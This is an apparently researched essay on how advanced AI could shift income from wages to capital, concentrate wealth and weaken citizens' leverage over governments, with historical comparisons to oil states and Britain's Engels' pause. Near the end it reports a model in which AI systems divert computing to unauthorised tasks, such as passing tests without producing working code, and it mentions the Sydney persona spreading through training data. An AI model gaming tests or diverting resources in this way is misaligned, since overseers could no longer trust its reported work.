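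This is the opposite of breakaway because owners save nothing here, whereas they save half their income in the earlier example. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than those who live mainly on wages, which makes breakaway more likely than a long decline. They also show that if investors plan far ahead and machines keep improving, saving is unlikely to fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

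Newer work supports the same conclusion. Edhan and Hellman describe a 2026 model by Caballero in which AI shifts income towards capital, the wealthy save more as they get richer, and the economy can settle into a self-sustaining state with far more capital. This depends on the wealthy continuing to save. If they or their heirs spent the money instead, workers would gain some customers but automation would lose some funding.

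## Who would receive the income from AI?

Most of the income from AI would go to the owners of inputs that rivals cannot easily supply, such as chips. Customers would also gain where competition lowers prices. A small share of Americans owns most of the country's capital, so if income shifted from wages to capital, the bottom half of households would get little of the gain, though their incomes would not necessarily fall.

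### Where a dollar goes

Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic a dollar to use Claude. PitchBook (2026), which sells investment data, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so providing the service cost about 56 cents per dollar of revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic expected an operating profit of roughly 5 cents per dollar that quarter. On those figures, the other 39 cents or so went on training new models, salaries and other expenses.

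Much of the dollar therefore goes to the companies that run data centres. They pay for electricity, buildings, staff and chips, and chip designers pay factories that depend on specialised machinery. Every company in this chain pays some wages and keeps some profit, and it can keep more if its customers have no other supplier. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Several companies further up the chain were also near-monopolies.

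The law firm may save far more than it spends on AI. Say it charges $500 for a contract and pays a paralegal $300 to draft it. AI can draft it using computing that costs $20 to provide, saving $280.

| Situation | Cost of AI to the firm | Price of the contract | Who keeps the $280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one law firm uses AI | $20 | $500 | The law firm |
| All law firms use AI, and AI developers compete | $20 | $220 | The client |
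| All law firms use AI, but one developer controls it | Almost $300 | Almost $500 | The developer |
| AI developers compete, but chips are scarce | Almost $300 | Almost $500 | The owners of chips |

The technology and the paralegal's $300 loss are the same in every row. In the second row, the client receives the gain as a lower price, so it never shows up as capital income.

Customers have benefited from earlier technologies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railways' engineers and owners. Customers could get a smaller share of the gains from AI if a few companies came to control it.

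### Why a few developers could dominate

Korinek and Vipra begin by noting that training a leading model costs a great deal before anyone uses it, while answering one more question costs very little. A developer with more customers therefore has a lower training cost per customer. The same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so a company that succeeds in one market can enter others cheaply.

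If training costs rise faster than revenue, fewer developers can survive. For example, if each developer spends $2 billion a year on training, and customers together pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, the market can support five developers. If training costs then triple to $6 billion each while the $10 billion only doubles to $20 billion, it can support three. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, but they were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster in the future.

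Online platforms competed fiercely and lost large sums for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra think AI could follow the same path, although network effects are weaker in AI. People join a social network because other people are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. User data helps developers improve their models, but it is not the main source of the models' quality.

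An AI developer can also use its best model to build the next one, a feedback loop that platforms lacked. If this helps the leader improve faster than its rivals, its lead keeps growing unless further progress becomes much harder. Barr said in July 2026 that this advantage might be unprecedented. In that scenario, productivity would grow more slowly at firms without access to the best AI, and their employees would fall behind those at firms that had it.

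Large technology companies could strengthen their position by combining several stages of production, as Google does by designing its own AI chips. A company that controls chips or data can deny them to competitors. But combining stages can also lower prices. If a chip maker and an AI developer each charge 50 per cent more than their costs, something that costs $100 to make sells for $225. A single company with the same markup would charge $150.

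### AI as a cheap commodity

While Korinek and Vipra were writing their paper, the market became more competitive. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which rivals selling nearly the same thing undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of serving one more customer.

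Meta gave away its Llama models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a free model can do a task well enough, other developers cannot charge much to do it. But somebody still has to pay for the training, and Meta could afford to because it earns its money from advertising.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit neither monopoly nor Bertrand competition. Its gross margin was 44 per cent, meaning customers paid about $1.80 for every dollar it cost to serve them, so price competition was not forcing prices down to running costs. But the company kept very little as profit, as one would expect if developers have to keep spending on better models to retain their customers. Investors are betting that the margins will last. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion requires gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent and revenue of at least $345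 billion in 2030. If margins were below 35 per cent, the company would be worth at least 70 per cent less.

AI could stay expensive even if models become cheap, because models need chips to run. Patel pointed out in June 2026 that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. As models improve, an hour of computing can do more valuable work, so people will pay more for it. In the same conversation, Trammell said that the value of a given amount of computation usually halves every 18 months as supply grows. High rents encourage companies to make more chips, so chip owners will keep this extra income only while demand outgrows supply. Patents and trade secrets could protect other owners for longer, and Trammell's Forethought essay includes goods protected in these ways among those that might stay scarce.

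Competition removes profits above the normal return on capital, but not the normal return itself. A data centre has to earn enough to repay its investors even if it has a hundred rivals. If machines did most of the work, these normal returns alone could make up most of the economy's income. Barr considers competition important for sharing the gains widely but does not expect it to reduce inequality by itself.

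### Who owns the capital

Barr reported in the same speech that the bottom half of American households hold less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth. The top tenth hold 59 per cent, and the top thousandth alone hold 15 per cent.

The table shows what this could mean if output doubled while labour's share fell from 55 to 25 per cent. It counts all non-wage income as capital income, ignores taxes and assumes that capital income is distributed in the same way as wealth.

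| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Total wages | 55 | 50 |
| Capital income | 45 | 150 |
| Capital income of the bottom half | Under 1.4 | Under 4.5 |
| Capital income of the top tenth | 26.6 | 88.5 |
| Capital income of the top thousandth | 6.8 | 22.5 |

Pay falls by 9 per cent while output doubles, which is absolute decoupling of pay. The bottom half's total income could still rise. If they earn a quarter of all wages, they lose 1.25 in pay and gain up to 3.15 from capital, which would raise their income from about 15.1 to at most 17, an increase of up to 13 per cent.

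Even that small rise depends on what the poorest half of Americans own. Trammell and Patel report that real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of their wealth. A cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips or robots, so its value may not rise with AI. Company shares would probably earn more, but the wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1 per cent. If capital income followed share ownership instead of total wealth, the bottom half would gain only about 1 from capital, and their total income would fall from 14.2 to 14.

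Pensions spread ownership more widely, but 42 per cent of Americans held no shares at all in 2022. Many people with pensions have too little in them to replace a salary. An account of $100,000 earns $5,000 a year at a return of 5 per cent. If AI doubled the return, the account would earn $10,000, a fifth of the income somebody would lose with a job paying $50,000. Some pensions promise a fixed income, so their members would gain nothing directly from higher returns. Social Security, the American state pension, relies mainly on taxes on wages, and in the example wages shrink.

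Pension savers have also missed much of the early growth in AI companies, because most cannot invest directly in private companies through a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension account. Trammell and Patel calculate that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The University of Michigan turned an early investment of $20 million in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web. Savers had some indirect exposure through public companies such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares to the public, but pension funds that buy those shares will benefit only from growth after that.

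### How automation can raise returns to wealth

The example keeps the distribution of wealth fixed, but automation could make it more unequal, as Moll, Rachel and Restrepo explain in *Uneven Growth* (2022). In Caselli and Manning's model, investors supply any amount of capital at a constant interest rate, so workers as a group gain from new technology. Moll and colleagues assume instead that people build up wealth gradually and that fortunes eventually break up, for instance when heirs spend them. Investors then supply more capital only if they earn a higher return. Automation increases firms' demand for capital, which permanently raises owners' return and leaves less for wages.

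A higher return also lets surviving fortunes grow larger before they break up. In a simplified version of the model, everyone starts with the same small fortune. A fraction p of fortunes break up each year, and the rest grow at a rate g relative to the economy. The richest fraction q of people then eventually own this share of all wealth:

share of wealth = q^(1 − g/p)

If p is 4 per cent and g is 2 per cent, the richest thousandth end up with about 3 per cent of all wealth. If a higher return raises g to 3 per cent, they end up with about 18 per cent, because the extra percentage point compounds over the life of a fortune.

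In this example, a new fortune also takes about 170 years to reach the top thousandth. Over the next few decades, automation would therefore increase inequality mostly by raising the income from existing fortunes.

One objection is that interest rates fell for decades while automation continued. Moll and colleagues reply that returns fell on safe assets such as government bonds, but not on productive capital. They conclude that automation explains part of the rise in American inequality.

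### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel apply this reasoning to a world where machines can replace people in nearly all work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines still needed people to operate them. Extra capital therefore lowered returns and raised wages, which limited inequality.

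If machines can produce without human workers, this correction stops working. Suppose one family has $1 million and another has $100 million. The first earns 10 per cent a year and saves half of it, while the second earns 12 per cent and saves four fifths. After 50 years the first family's wealth has grown 11-fold, but the second family, which started out 100 times richer than the first, is now about 850 times richer. Trammell and Patel expect such gaps to keep widening unless governments tax capital heavily. Almost everything would then belong to the people who were richest when machines replaced workers, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most.

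New fortunes currently interrupt this process, because founders and early employees get part of the value of fast-growing firms. Trammell and Patel argue that this would end once AI did the work of entrepreneurs, since the AI's owners would collect the gains. Young people could no longer save from wages either, so most would depend on inheritance. If one generation spent the family's capital, its descendants could rarely rebuild it.

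Much depends on whether the rich would keep earning higher returns than everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises another essay's argument that they would not. If AI gave everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate and the relative gaps between them would stay as they are today. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could help small savers pool their money, but they expect the rich to keep some advantage because the fastest-growing companies may stay private and better advice may cost more. In either case, someone who starts with nothing would stay far behind.

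### Saving, inheritance and competition among owners

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital would take all income. People invest only if the return covers the value their machines lose and a reward for waiting. AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value each year as better versions appear. If savers also want 3 per cent, a machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price every year. Once there are so many machines that another would earn less, people invest only to replace old ones, and capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

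This objection is weaker than it looks, because machines often lose value when new ones get cheaper. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and produces goods worth $40,000 a year. If the price of the same robot new falls to $70,000, the owner of the old one loses $30,000, but a new buyer can earn 57 per cent a year instead of 40, as long as the goods keep their price. Falling prices can therefore attract more investment. Even if Albrecht is right, the earlier example already assumes a capital share of 75 per cent, and the bottom half gets little of the growth there.

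Saving habits could change too. In *Is Piketty's “Second Law of Capitalism” Fundamental*, Krusell and Smith (2014) criticised Piketty for assuming that people keep saving the same share of their income after depreciation even when growth slows, which would require them to save a growing share of their income before depreciation. This criticism weakens Trammell and Patel's argument less, because they expect fast growth and need to assume only that some rich people keep saving more than others. Their argument does require those people's heirs to do the same, which is a lot to assume over a century, though family trusts that limit what heirs can spend would make it more likely.

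Large families could also divide a fortune. Sinn, in *Piketty's World Formula*, argues that if the rich have more children than the poor, wealth will eventually spread among their heirs. This works well when returns are low. If every generation has three heirs and lasts 30 years, a fortune must grow by 3.7 per cent a year for each heir to receive as much as the parent did. At the returns Trammell and Patel expect, most fortunes would grow much faster than that. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, adds that AI might cure ageing, in which case the owners would not die and their heirs would inherit little.

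Competition among owners is a more serious challenge. Trammell and Patel compare capital to oases in a desert. Suppose the owners sell 1,000 litres of water a day at $1 a litre. If they double the supply by digging more wells and the price falls to 40 cents, their combined daily income drops from $1,000 to $800 and everyone else gets cheap water. If the price falls only to 70 cents, their income rises to $1,400. Trammell and Patel expect AI to resemble the second case because robots can do so many different things. This is plausible if new inventions keep giving robots more to do, but nobody has measured how quickly people would tire of what robots make.

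Some critics think ownership would stop mattering. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could satisfy every material want. He also doubts that today's property laws would survive such abundance. Zvi also doubts that those laws would last, partly because AI systems might end up holding the capital, but disagrees that markets would provide for everyone. Zvi argues that people with no capital and no work they could sell would starve unless someone gave them money, however cheap food became. Zvi is not worried about inequality itself, since a person with plenty loses nothing when someone else owns far more, but worries that the very rich could use their wealth to gain political power.

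### Countries that own little of the AI industry

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers who produced little because they lacked modern equipment and methods, so importing these raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel argue that this advantage would disappear if machines could replace workers, because investors would no longer need to go where labour was cheap. Income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

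Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil rather than its workforce. But income from resources is only about 5 per cent of the world's total, so it could not support all poor countries even if they owned every mine and oil well. Foreigners often own these mines and wells, including about half of those in South Africa.

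A country that owns no AI companies can still gain as a customer, through cheaper medical advice or software. Whether it gains overall depends partly on what it used to sell. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from call centres that serve foreign companies, and AI can do the same work for $2 billion. The foreign companies save $8 billion, and the other $2 billion goes to the AI industry. If the call-centre workers find other jobs that bring in $6 billion, the country loses $4 billion a year in income. It is worse off overall unless its people gain at least that much from using cheap AI, which is more likely if AI becomes a commodity than if a few foreign companies can set the price.

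## Would governments still depend on their citizens?

Governments would depend on their citizens much less if AI could replace people as workers, officials and soldiers, because they could then fund the state by taxing AI companies and run it with machines. Whether governments would also stop serving their citizens is less certain. Some democracies have stayed healthy despite a large income from oil or diamonds, but they still needed human workers, officials and soldiers.

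### How usefulness protects people

People's economic usefulness may protect more than just their pay. A government that needs taxes has a reason to build schools and courts, since educated people with secure property earn more. If it needs soldiers, it has a reason not to mistreat the families they come from. Firms have to attract staff and please customers.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on each child's schooling, which raises the tax that child later pays by $8,000 a year. Over a 40-year career, the government gets back $320,000. If machines do the work instead, it gets back nothing, and a minister who cared only about revenue would spend the money on power stations for data centres.

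Some history supports this argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Charles Tilly's view that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron later let rulers arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

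People gain leverage from their work only if they can refuse to do it, though, so being useful has never been enough by itself. Enslaved people on cotton plantations, for example, were very profitable to their owners and had no rights.

The full argument has several steps, and most of them are assumptions:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Governments and firms need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things | True today |
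| This need is a major reason why they look after people | A disputed reading of history |
| AI becomes able to replace people in nearly all of these roles | Assumption about technology |
| The income from AI goes to governments and a few owners | Assumption about ownership |
| Elections, courts and customs stop protecting people once nobody needs them | Assumption, and the main point of dispute |
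| Competition punishes governments and firms that keep relying on people | Assumption, more plausible for firms than for governments |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In these scenarios, people could lose influence even while their incomes were still rising.

### Where the money comes from now

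The American government still depends heavily on wages. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), from Congress's budget office, gives these figures for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025:

| Source | Revenue ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,656 | 51% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33% |
| Corporate income taxes | 452 | 9% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% |
| Other | 183 | 3% |
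| Total | 5,235 | 100% |

Individuals also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so the top two rows overstate the contribution of wages. A closer measure is the income tax and social insurance contributions that employers send in with each payroll. U.S. Treasury (2025) puts these at $3.51 trillion before refunds, or 67 per cent of federal revenue. If all $327 billion of individual refunds went to employees, the share would be 61 per cent. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) shows that withheld taxes again made up 67 per cent of revenue in the first seven months of fiscal 2026.

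If pay fell by half and tax rates stayed the same, the government would lose about $1.75 trillion a year. Corporate income tax would have to raise nearly five times as much as it does now to replace that revenue, although taxes on owners' personal income would make up some of the loss. The government therefore has a strong fiscal interest in preventing a collapse in wages.

That interest would weaken if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages. This was not yet happening in 2025, when corporate tax receipts fell by 15 per cent, partly because Congress let companies deduct more of certain investments.

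### Comparing AI with oil

Drago and Laine compare a government that lives on AI income to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Both take enormous amounts of capital to develop, and the few companies and governments that control them can earn money without relying on most of the population.

Many resource-rich countries have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. There are several explanations, but Drago and Laine emphasise incentives. A ruler who sells oil needs wells, roads and a port, but gains little from educating people who don't work in the oil industry. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies similar incentives to neglect people, which they call the intelligence curse.

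This also weakens the hope that demand for human-made services will protect workers. Parents may strongly prefer a human teacher, but Drago and Laine argue that nobody will have a reason to pay for the school if parents have little money and the government gains nothing from educated citizens.

They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army. AI could keep improving and do those jobs too. They add that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind countries that did not.

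Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from these resources, yet Norway is one of the richest countries in the world and nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The source of a government's revenue does not determine how it treats its people.

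Another difference is that many oil states own their oil, whereas private shareholders own most AI companies, so governments would have to tax those companies to get revenue from AI. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies, rather than from millions of workers, would need the companies' cooperation, and they could demand influence in return.

### Norway, Botswana and earlier institutions

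Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and started to keep the income. If they are right, AI profits might damage democracy more if they go to a government than if they go to many private shareholders.

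The institutions a country has when the wealth arrives seem to matter a great deal. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy for more than half a century before it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The government saved much of its oil income in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries without those foundations could easily copy Norway's approach.

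Botswana shows that a country need not be rich first. It was among the poorest in the world when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence. It has held regular elections ever since, and for decades its economy grew faster than almost any other. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and gave up power. The economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson attribute Botswana's success partly to much older institutions, including public assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. However, unemployment and inequality have remained high.

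This evidence is encouraging for established democracies, where much of the AI industry is based. But countries with good institutions also differ from others in many ways, so the institutions may not be the whole explanation. Norway also gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil. Its experience shows that a democracy can survive a large income from outside the labour market, but not that it could survive if its people's work became worthless.

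Autocracies with similar wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine describe how the political scientists Eibl and Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and both were very poor in the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money.

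Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising. Even where the threat works, it may bring people better living standards without political power, as in Oman, where people got clinics and schools but no right to choose their ruler.

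### How the checks could fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and government even if no one seizes power and no AI system rebels. People exert some of this influence through deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence because nothing works without them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. AI could weaken both kinds.

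Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems earned more of the income and made more of the decisions, production would follow human wants less closely. This change could begin before AI can do the work, since students and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always spread through people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would no longer hold if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. They mention "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared its replies online, the replies entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make some unrelated models behave like Sydney.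 Sydney did little harm, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism is dangerous.

Governments would no longer need human taxpayers, or soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. AI might also draft laws too complex for people to understand without its help. Elections could continue but have less effect on what governments do.

One might expect a healthy part of society to correct the others, for instance by using the state to redistribute income. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why this could fail:

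- Influence can also do harm. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.
- A remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.
- The pressure to use AI affects firms, governments and individuals at the same time, so there may be no unaffected part of society to correct the rest.

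The milder outcome they describe is relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control less and less of what happens. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence on the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could struggle to get food, land or energy even in an economy that looked rich. This distinction is about control, whereas relative and absolute decoupling are about income, so a household could have ten times its present income and still be relatively disempowered.

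The argument is strongest where it explains why redistribution might restore people's incomes but not their power. It is weaker on why the damage should spread. Money can corrupt politics, but governments can also restrain companies, as they eventually did with tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires the harmful pressures to be stronger than these restraints. They rely on competition to make them stronger, but don't measure how strong competition is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes a similar danger seriously but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. He thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

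### Voters, owners and retired people

An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a banker's, so elected politicians would have a reason to fund schools and hospitals even if neither brought in revenue. This fits Drago and Laine's account, in which powerful organisations care about people who can earn them money or threaten their hold on power. AI income removes the first reason, but the second remains as long as elections decide who governs.

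The reply is that election results and court rulings take effect only if people enforce them. Today, a president who tried to stay in office after losing an election would need thousands of soldiers and police officers to support him, and many might refuse. If machines did their jobs and obeyed his orders, neither voters nor judges could remove him.

Drago and Laine note that with an automated military, a president would need fewer people to agree to a military action, but software could also limit what the AI force was permitted to do. They are unsure whether coups would become easier overall. Much would depend on who could change the software, and voters can still settle that by law.

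The owners of AI are also citizens, and they too want courts, clean air and protection from tyranny. This would protect everyone if ownership were widespread, but ownership is concentrated, and the interests of large shareholders differ from those of people who live on benefits. In countries that import AI, many of the owners would be foreigners who could not vote there.

Even shareholders might not be secure forever, because their shares are worth something only while a government enforces property rights. A ruler with an automated army would not need shareholders' consent to take their companies, but might still need their expertise for a time.

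Retired people are the best evidence that a group can do well without working. According to CBO, the US federal government spent $1.57 trillion on Social Security and $0.99 trillion on Medicare in fiscal 2025. Together, the two programs made up 37 per cent of all federal spending, and most of the money went to older people. A government concerned only with future revenue would be unlikely to spend so much on people who have mostly stopped generating it.

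Retirement differs from a world without work, though. Pensioners paid contributions while they were employed, and today's workers support the system because they expect to benefit from it later. A generation that had never worked could not claim to have earned its income, and there would be no working majority to defend that income. Pensions would also need another source of money if wages collapsed.

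Still, the pension system shows that promises and votes can protect people for decades after employers stop needing them. If that protection can last, the period before AI replaces most work is especially important, because people can still use their economic leverage to secure rights that would outlast that leverage. Norway's example also suggests that timing matters, since its institutions were in place before the oil money arrived.

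### Can output rise while serving people less?

The most extreme form of this worry is that the economy could grow while doing less for people. Pinter's model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026) gives this claim only limited support. The model covers firms whose AI systems divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners did not authorise. For example, a coding system might spend its time passing tests without writing software that works.

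In this model, diversion lowers output, wages and owners' dividends for a given amount of AI capacity. Markets restrain it to some extent. When AI systems do less useful work, demand for workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. An AI system that gives some weight to profit then has a reason to return to useful work.

This restraint can fail if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that affects every firm. The risk reduces the expected profit from useful work but not AI systems' reward for passing tests, so they divert more and the risk rises further. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy could settle with AI systems diverting either 3 per cent or 87 per cent of their capacity. By his equations, output would be about a third lower in the second case, even before any disaster.

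The closest support for the claim comes from investment. Firms ignore the risk that their own AI creates for others, so they can install too much of it. In another example, they install 1 unit of AI capacity, although 0.86 units would be best for people. The extra 0.14 units add to output, but they cost more than they are worth once the risk to others is included. Output is higher and welfare is lower, but the cause is wasteful investment rather than production for something other than people.

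Pinter also shows wages falling while output rises, but here the cause is AI taking over more tasks, not misalignment. When labour's share falls from 65 to 55 per cent, output rises by 5 per cent and wages fall by 11 per cent. Diversion also falls, from 11 to 7 per cent of capacity, because useful work has become more rewarding.

The model cannot test the extreme claim directly, because all wages and dividends in it go to people. A direct test would need a model in which AI systems keep income of their own, or in which owners go on building machines for purposes that benefit nobody else.

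## What would decoupling look like in practice?

Decoupling would probably look fairly ordinary at first. Output and profits would grow quickly, most people would keep their jobs, and pay would rise slowly or fall by less than 1 per cent a year. But after twenty years, workers could be far behind, as many economists believe happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

### Britain from 1780 to 1840

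British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent, according to figures used in *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009). Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen estimates that profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half.

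In Allen's explanation, inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine made each worker more productive, but workers needed factories to use them, and growing towns needed houses and roads. Capital was a poor substitute for labour, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, so growth required more of both. If inventions let 100 workers do what used to take 130, but there is only enough workshop space for the work of 110, employers compete for workshops instead of workers, and workshop owners collect most of the gain. Rapid population growth made the shortage of capital worse. In Allen's simulation without that population growth, wages barely lag behind output.

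High profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Workers on average saved nothing, but landlords and capitalists saved part of their income. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 per cent of GDP in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The rise in wages came too late for many who started work in 1800, because the average real wage did not grow over the next thirty years.

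Economic historians dispute the size of the gap. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's method should have given output growth of 39 per cent, not 46. Other estimates of wage growth over the same sixty years are higher. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, argue that estimates based on day wages understate what workers earned, and their own data imply growth of 35 per cent. Gregory Clark's figure is 46.5 per cent, which would leave no gap, though Allen found that an earlier version of Clark's wage series showed a milder pause.

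Crafts keeps Allen's wage data but uses newer estimates of output and compares wages with two sets of prices:

| | Change from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +38% |
| Real wage, at the prices of what workers bought | +21% |
| Real wage, at the prices of what Britain produced | +44% |

Factories made cotton cloth and other exports much cheaper, so the prices of British products fell relative to workers' cost of living. Wages kept up with the value of what workers produced, and by Crafts's figures labour's share of income was 57 per cent in 1780 and 59 per cent in 1840. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 per cent in 1770 to 9 per cent in 1860.

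Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for a technology that cuts labour's share of income. He is probably right, since he had better output data than Allen. But his figures also show that living standards fell behind output, and anyone watching only labour's share would have missed this.

Some workers did much worse than the average. Mechanical spinning at first helped handloom weavers by giving them plenty of yarn, and their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then took over their work. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

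AI might not repeat this history. In the Caixin column *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' pause recur?", 2026), Li Jia and Zhang Dandan point out that modern capital markets can mobilise savings faster, so a shortage of capital need not last for decades. But in Allen's account, the British pause ended because extra machines made workers more valuable. If AI mainly replaces workers, extra investment could widen the gap instead. Politics has also changed since then, when, as O'Connor notes in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, British workers had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state.

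### Three paths over twenty years

Three invented economies illustrate what households, firms and governments might experience. No probabilities are assigned to them. Each starts with output of 100 and total pay of 53, roughly the current ratio of pay to output in American businesses. The table assumes that the workforce stays the same size, that household consumption equals 90 per cent of pay plus 40 per cent of other income, and that governments collect 30 per cent of pay and 15 per cent of other income in tax.

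| | Start | Shared growth | Relative decoupling | Absolute decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Labour share | 53% | 53% | 25% | 15% |
| Total pay | 53 | 80 | 75 | 45 |
| All other income | 47 | 70 | 225 | 255 |
| Household consumption | 67 | 100 | 158 | 143 |
| Consumption as a share of output | 67% | 67% | 53% | 48% |
| Tax receipts | 23 | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Share of tax that comes from pay | 69% | 69% | 40% | 26% |

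Workers earn slightly more under shared growth than under relative decoupling, although the economy is half the size.

Under shared growth, output and pay both grow by 2 per cent a year. This resembles what Barr calls gradual adoption, in which some occupations disappear and others emerge, and unemployment may rise for a while before people retrain. A graduate who would have prepared accounts might instead check ones prepared by AI. House prices rise roughly in line with incomes, and power companies have time to build for the data centres. Tax receipts grow by half without higher rates, although teachers and nurses also cost more to employ.

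This path requires new tasks to replace the work AI takes over. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation and about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear.

Under relative decoupling, output grows by 5.6 per cent a year and pay by 1.7 per cent. People with secure jobs might notice little except that shareholders are getting much richer. Firms expand without hiring many people, so those looking for a first job have the most trouble. Income other than pay nearly quintuples, and the people who receive it can outbid workers for houses in the best places. Data centres also compete with households for electricity.

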